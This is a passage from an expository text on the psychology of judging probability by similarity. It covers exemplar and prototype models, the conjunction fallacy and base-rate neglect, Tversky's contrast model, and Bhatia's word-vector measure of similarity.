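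Judging by similarity can work well even with only two remembered cities. Suppose one is large and has all nine features, and the other is small and has none. If each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by s = 0.5, a new city with six of the features has a similarity of 0.5³ to the large city and 0.5⁶ to the small one, a ratio of 8 to 1. With five features, the ratio is 2 to 1. Judging by similarity is then equivalent to counting the features that suggest a city is large, which is a good method when one knows very little. This may be one reason why heuristics generally serve people well, as Tversky and Kahneman remarked of theirs, although the example concerns remembered cases rather than stereotypes.

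### Summed similarity as an estimate of likelihood

Tenenbaum and Griffiths briefly connected these models with the definitions based on probability, noting that summed similarity is "essentially a nonparametric estimate of likelihood", meaning an estimate that does not assume the category has any particular shape. This was their explanation for why summed similarity had predicted people's judgments about as badly as likelihood in their test with mammals.

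The insects show why. For any stored insect, the similarities of all 16 possible feature combinations add up to (1 + s)⁴. Dividing by this total turns the similarities into probabilities, as if each remembered insect stood for itself and, to a lesser extent, for others like it. Averaging over the n_A remembered insects in category A gives an estimate of the likelihood:

estimated P(t|A) = (sum of S(t,x) over cases in A) / [n_A × (1 + s)⁴]

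When s is 0.1, the estimate for 1110 is 6.0% in A and 11.7% in B, while the actual shares are 3.3% and 16.7%. The estimates are closer together because similar insects contribute to them, and they approach the actual shares as s approaches 0.

One can now rewrite the exemplar model. The sum for each category is its estimated likelihood times the number of cases, apart from a factor that cancels out, so

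p(A) = n_A × estimated P(t|A) / [n_A × estimated P(t|A) + n_B × estimated P(t|B)]

This is Bayes' rule, with the number of remembered cases in each category as its base rate. The prototype model uses the same formula with one stored case per category, so it gives a normalised likelihood based on a very crude estimate. When the models are written this way, calculating similarity is the same as calculating likelihood.

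The equivalence suggests that people could estimate a likelihood from how strongly a new case resembles the ones they remember. They would not need to count cases or rely on the impressions of frequency that Tversky and Kahneman had ruled out.

But the exemplar model has trouble explaining the errors that made the heuristic famous. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 bank tellers are feminists. Suppose each feminist teller has a similarity of 0.2 to Linda and each of the others has a similarity of 0.02.

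| | Feminist bank tellers | All bank tellers |
|---|---|---|
| Summed similarity | 20 | 38 |
| Average similarity | 0.2 | 0.038 |

Every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so Linda's summed similarity to remembered bank tellers can't be smaller than her summed similarity to remembered feminist bank tellers. A person who adds up similarities will therefore obey the conjunction rule. The conjunction fallacy appears if the person instead averages the similarities, which estimates the likelihood and leaves out the number of cases, or compares Linda with a prototype of each group. The summing model that people use to learn about insects might therefore not describe how they judge Linda.

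The model implies that the effect of base rates depends on how people learn them. The participants who judged Jack read that there were 30 or 70 engineers, but reading a number does not store that many examples in memory. *Memory and Probability*, which adds interference between memories to similarity, also assumes that people rely on the experiences they retrieve and not on statistical information such as base rates. *Associative Judgment and Vector Space Semantics* (Bhatia, 2017) cites studies finding that people seldom neglect base rates they have learned from experience, which fits both accounts.

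### Exemplars against relative likelihood

In 2005, Nilsson, Olsson and Juslin compared the exemplar model with three versions of the representativeness heuristic. One used similarity to a prototype, another used relative likelihood, and the third added up the support from separate pieces of evidence. They also tested a model based on how often a cue had occurred with an outcome. Galesic, Goode and colleagues (2018) report in *Using Tversky's contrast model to investigate how features of similarity affect judgments* that exemplar memory outperformed all of these in a range of tasks. They say it did better because it responds to both a case's similarity to remembered members of other categories and how common those members are.

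Nilsson, Juslin and Olsson (2008) continued this work in *Exemplars in the mist* by asking what people have in memory when they seem to use the heuristic. Galesic and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that judged probability depends on more than similarity.

These results count against relative likelihood as a complete account, since it leaves out how common each category is. People may still use likelihoods, because the winning model estimates them and combines them with base rates. The results also don't carry over directly to personality sketches, because participants in category-learning experiments learn the categories case by case, with feedback, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's participants read a paragraph and a question. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) remark that psychologists have studied probabilistic reasoning and category learning extensively but seldom together, and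 cite the 2005 paper as an exception.

The idea that only beginners rely on prototypes is also hard to reconcile with Tversky and Kahneman's study of internists. The internists had years of experience with patients, but they still judged an untypical symptom together with a typical one to be more probable than the untypical symptom alone.

### Changing how similar things seem

If people judge probability by similarity, anything that changes similarity should change judged probability too. Galesic and colleagues tested this with a model that Tversky had published in 1977, the one that Bordalo and colleagues later adapted for their theory of recall. In its original form, this contrast model uses features instead of probabilities:

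S(a,b) = α f(features of both) − β f(features of a only) − γ f(features of b only)

The function f measures how prominent the features are, and α, β and γ are weights. Tversky found that people attend more to shared features when they judge similarity and more to distinctive features when they judge difference. Two familiar countries have many features of both kinds, so people can judge them both more similar and more different than two obscure ones. Tversky's participants judged West and East Germany this way relative to Ceylon and Nepal.

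Galesic and colleagues used personality adjectives to describe invented citizens of 15th-century Florence. On each trial, participants saw two pairs of citizens, a "rich" pair with six adjectives per person and a "poor" pair with two. Some participants chose the pair whose members were more (or less) similar to each other. Others chose the pair whose members were more (or less) likely to belong to the same family.

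| Question | Share choosing the rich pair |
|---|---|
| More similar | 49% |
| Less similar | 62% |
| More likely to be one family | 53% |
| Less likely to be one family | 65% |

If each pair had a fixed degree of similarity, the first two figures would add up to 100%, since the pair that is not more similar must be less similar. They add up to 111%. The two figures for probability should also add up to 100%, but they add up to 118%. Both totals were significantly above 100%, as the contrast model predicts if people judge families by similarity.

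A simpler explanation, however, is that people are somewhat inclined to choose whatever stands out. Galesic and colleagues had selected pairs for which everyone in a pretest agreed that the rich one stood out more, so this inclination would push both totals above 100% without any change in the weights.

Their second experiment tested the effect of context. Tversky had found that England and Israel seem more alike beside Syria and Iran than beside Syria and France, because people group the four countries differently in each set. Galesic and colleagues asked 118 people which of three citizens was most similar to a fourth, or most likely to be from the same family. Replacing one of the three changed the natural grouping and shifted choices between the other two by an average of 22 percentage points for similarity and 21 for probability.

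The two figures are very close, but they may not mean that similarity itself changed. Suppose Amadora and Rosa are both candidates for Fiorenza's relative, and the new citizen closely resembles Amadora. Some people who would have chosen Amadora will choose the new citizen instead, so Amadora's share falls even if she seems as much like Fiorenza as before. Dividing choices this way is not an error when the question is about probability.

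The experiments show that judgments of similarity and probability change together when researchers alter the descriptions or the alternatives. This goes beyond the correlations for Tom W. and Linda, because those studies did not vary similarity independently. Galesic and colleagues avoided claiming that the two judgments are identical, and thought that more prominent information about the number and size of the families might have changed the results. Bar-Hillel had earlier also found that judged probability was strongly related to similarity, using materials for which similarity and probability did not coincide.

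The contrast model also makes one possible test of the likelihood ratio less decisive. If Steve seems less representative of librarians when people compare librarians with archivists instead of farmers, the cause could be a lower ratio, or it could be that shyness and order are less prominent features because they no longer distinguish the occupations.

### Similarity measured from text

The experimenter decides what features invented insects or Florentines have. For a description such as Linda's, somebody has to choose which features to compare, and that choice brings back the risk of circularity. Bhatia avoided it by measuring similarity from large collections of text. In a word-vector model, each word is a list of a few hundred numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. Bhatia used three existing sets of vectors, one of which came from news articles containing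 about 100 billion words.

To compare a description with a possible answer, Bhatia averaged the vectors of the words in each and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two averages:

A(q,r) = (q · r) / (|q| × |r|)

Here q is the average for the question and r is the average for the response. The cosine is 1 when q and r point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

A two-dimensional example shows how this produces the conjunction fallacy. Suppose "feminist" lies at 20 degrees from Linda's description and "bank teller" at 80 degrees on the same side. If both have the same length and equal weight, their average lies at 50 degrees. The cosines are 0.94 for "feminist", 0.64 for "feminist bank teller" and 0.17 for "bank teller", the order in which most people ranked them. The order was the same with all three sets of real vectors. "Feminist bank teller" was also a better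 match than "bank teller who wears socks" in all three, although more people wear socks than are feminists.

Bhatia then used the vectors to predict how often people chose each answer, or what probability they gave it, in four earlier datasets and a new one. For the new dataset, 50 people each named a hobby, some adjectives describing a person with that hobby, and a likely and an unlikely occupation for that person. This produced 82 problems like Linda's, which another 300 people answered. The table shows the share of variation in people's answers that the statistical model explained with each set of vectors.

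| Judgments | Word2Vec | Eigenwords | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions whose parts fit together well or badly | 8% | 9% | 14% |
| Conjunctions of probable and improbable parts | 13% | 8% | 16% |
| Added details that are supported or merely common | 33% | 27% | 38% |
| Problems written by participants | 55% | 54% | 56% |
| Descriptions with a base rate of 30% or 70% | 27% | 4% | 21% |

The vectors did best on the largest set of conjunction problems. No psychologist had designed these problems to produce a particular result, but their writers had chosen adjectives that suited the hobby and an occupation that clashed with it, so a strong relation with word associations is not surprising. For the base-rate problems, Bhatia entered the base rate into the analysis separately. The result is evidence that resemblance to the description affects the answers, but it does not explain why people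 give the base rate so little weight.

Bhatia's method nevertheless comes closest to a specification that anyone can apply to a new question without first collecting ratings. It also worked for events with no description to match. The similarity between "earthquake" and a country's name correlated at 0.44 with the probability people gave to an earthquake there within a year. The correlation was 0.90 for famous people and their judged chance of winning an Academy Award.

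These correlations are hard to interpret because word vectors reflect how often words occur near one another, and newspapers mention earthquakes together with Japan partly because Japan has many of them. The measure therefore reflects frequency as well as resemblance, and it cannot distinguish a person who judges by similarity from one who has a rough sense of how often earthquakes happen in Japan. Bhatia suggests that it may not distinguish association from confirmation either, and that association could be the way people assess how strongly a description supports an answer.

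Bhatia acknowledges other limits of the method. Averaging ignores grammar, so it cannot properly distinguish "feminist and bank teller" from "feminist or bank teller" or "feminist and not a bank teller". The method also cannot explain why people make fewer errors when asked for frequencies. The cosine is the same in both directions, whereas Tversky and Kahneman allowed that a person might represent an occupation better than the occupation represents the person. The contrast model permits this asymmetry if β and γ differ. Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017) note in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation* that cognitive scientists have long criticised treating similarity as distance in a space, because human judgments of similarity violate many of the properties of distance.

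### What remains unspecified outside the laboratory

In the Deathbug experiment, the researchers knew the four features, the two categories and every insect the students had seen, so only s was unknown. Almost none of this is known for Steve. The neighbour's description could be divided into five features or fifteen, each with its own mismatch value. Under the multiplicative rule, treating "need for order" and "passion for detail" as two features instead of one squares the penalty for a librarian who has neither. If researchers make these choices to fit people's answers, the model no longer predicts those answers.

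It is also unclear which librarians people would compare Steve with. Many people have met only a few and know of others through films, jokes and hearsay. An experiment by Olsson and Juslin suggests that second-hand knowledge can still become attached to particular cases. They put 40 students in pairs and had both members judge how poisonous some invented insects were. One member, the teacher, learned the correct values and wrote instructions for the other, who received no feedback.

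Most teachers wrote only rules, such as starting at 50 and adding 2 for short grey legs, but their students showed signs of judging by remembered insects. As a group, students were more accurate with insects they had seen before than with new ones, and they were reluctant to give values beyond the range they had seen in training. Olsson and Juslin call this "pseudo-experience", because the students remembered insects together with values they had worked out themselves. Individuals differed greatly, and some seem to have applied the rules throughout.

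If people do the same with occupations, the librarians in a reader's memory may be shy because of the stereotype. Comparing Steve with them would then give much the same answer as comparing him with a prototype. Their number would also reflect how often the reader had thought about librarians rather than how many there are, so the exemplar model's sensitivity to frequency would no longer prevent base-rate neglect.

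The multiplicative rule and the cosine both compare one item with another, so measuring how similar three widgets are to a factory's whole output requires a further rule for comparing sets. Tenenbaum and Griffiths point out that the obvious rules fail. The three nearly identical widgets of average size are the most similar to the average widget and come closest to minimising the average distance to the rest of the output, yet people rated them the least representative sample.
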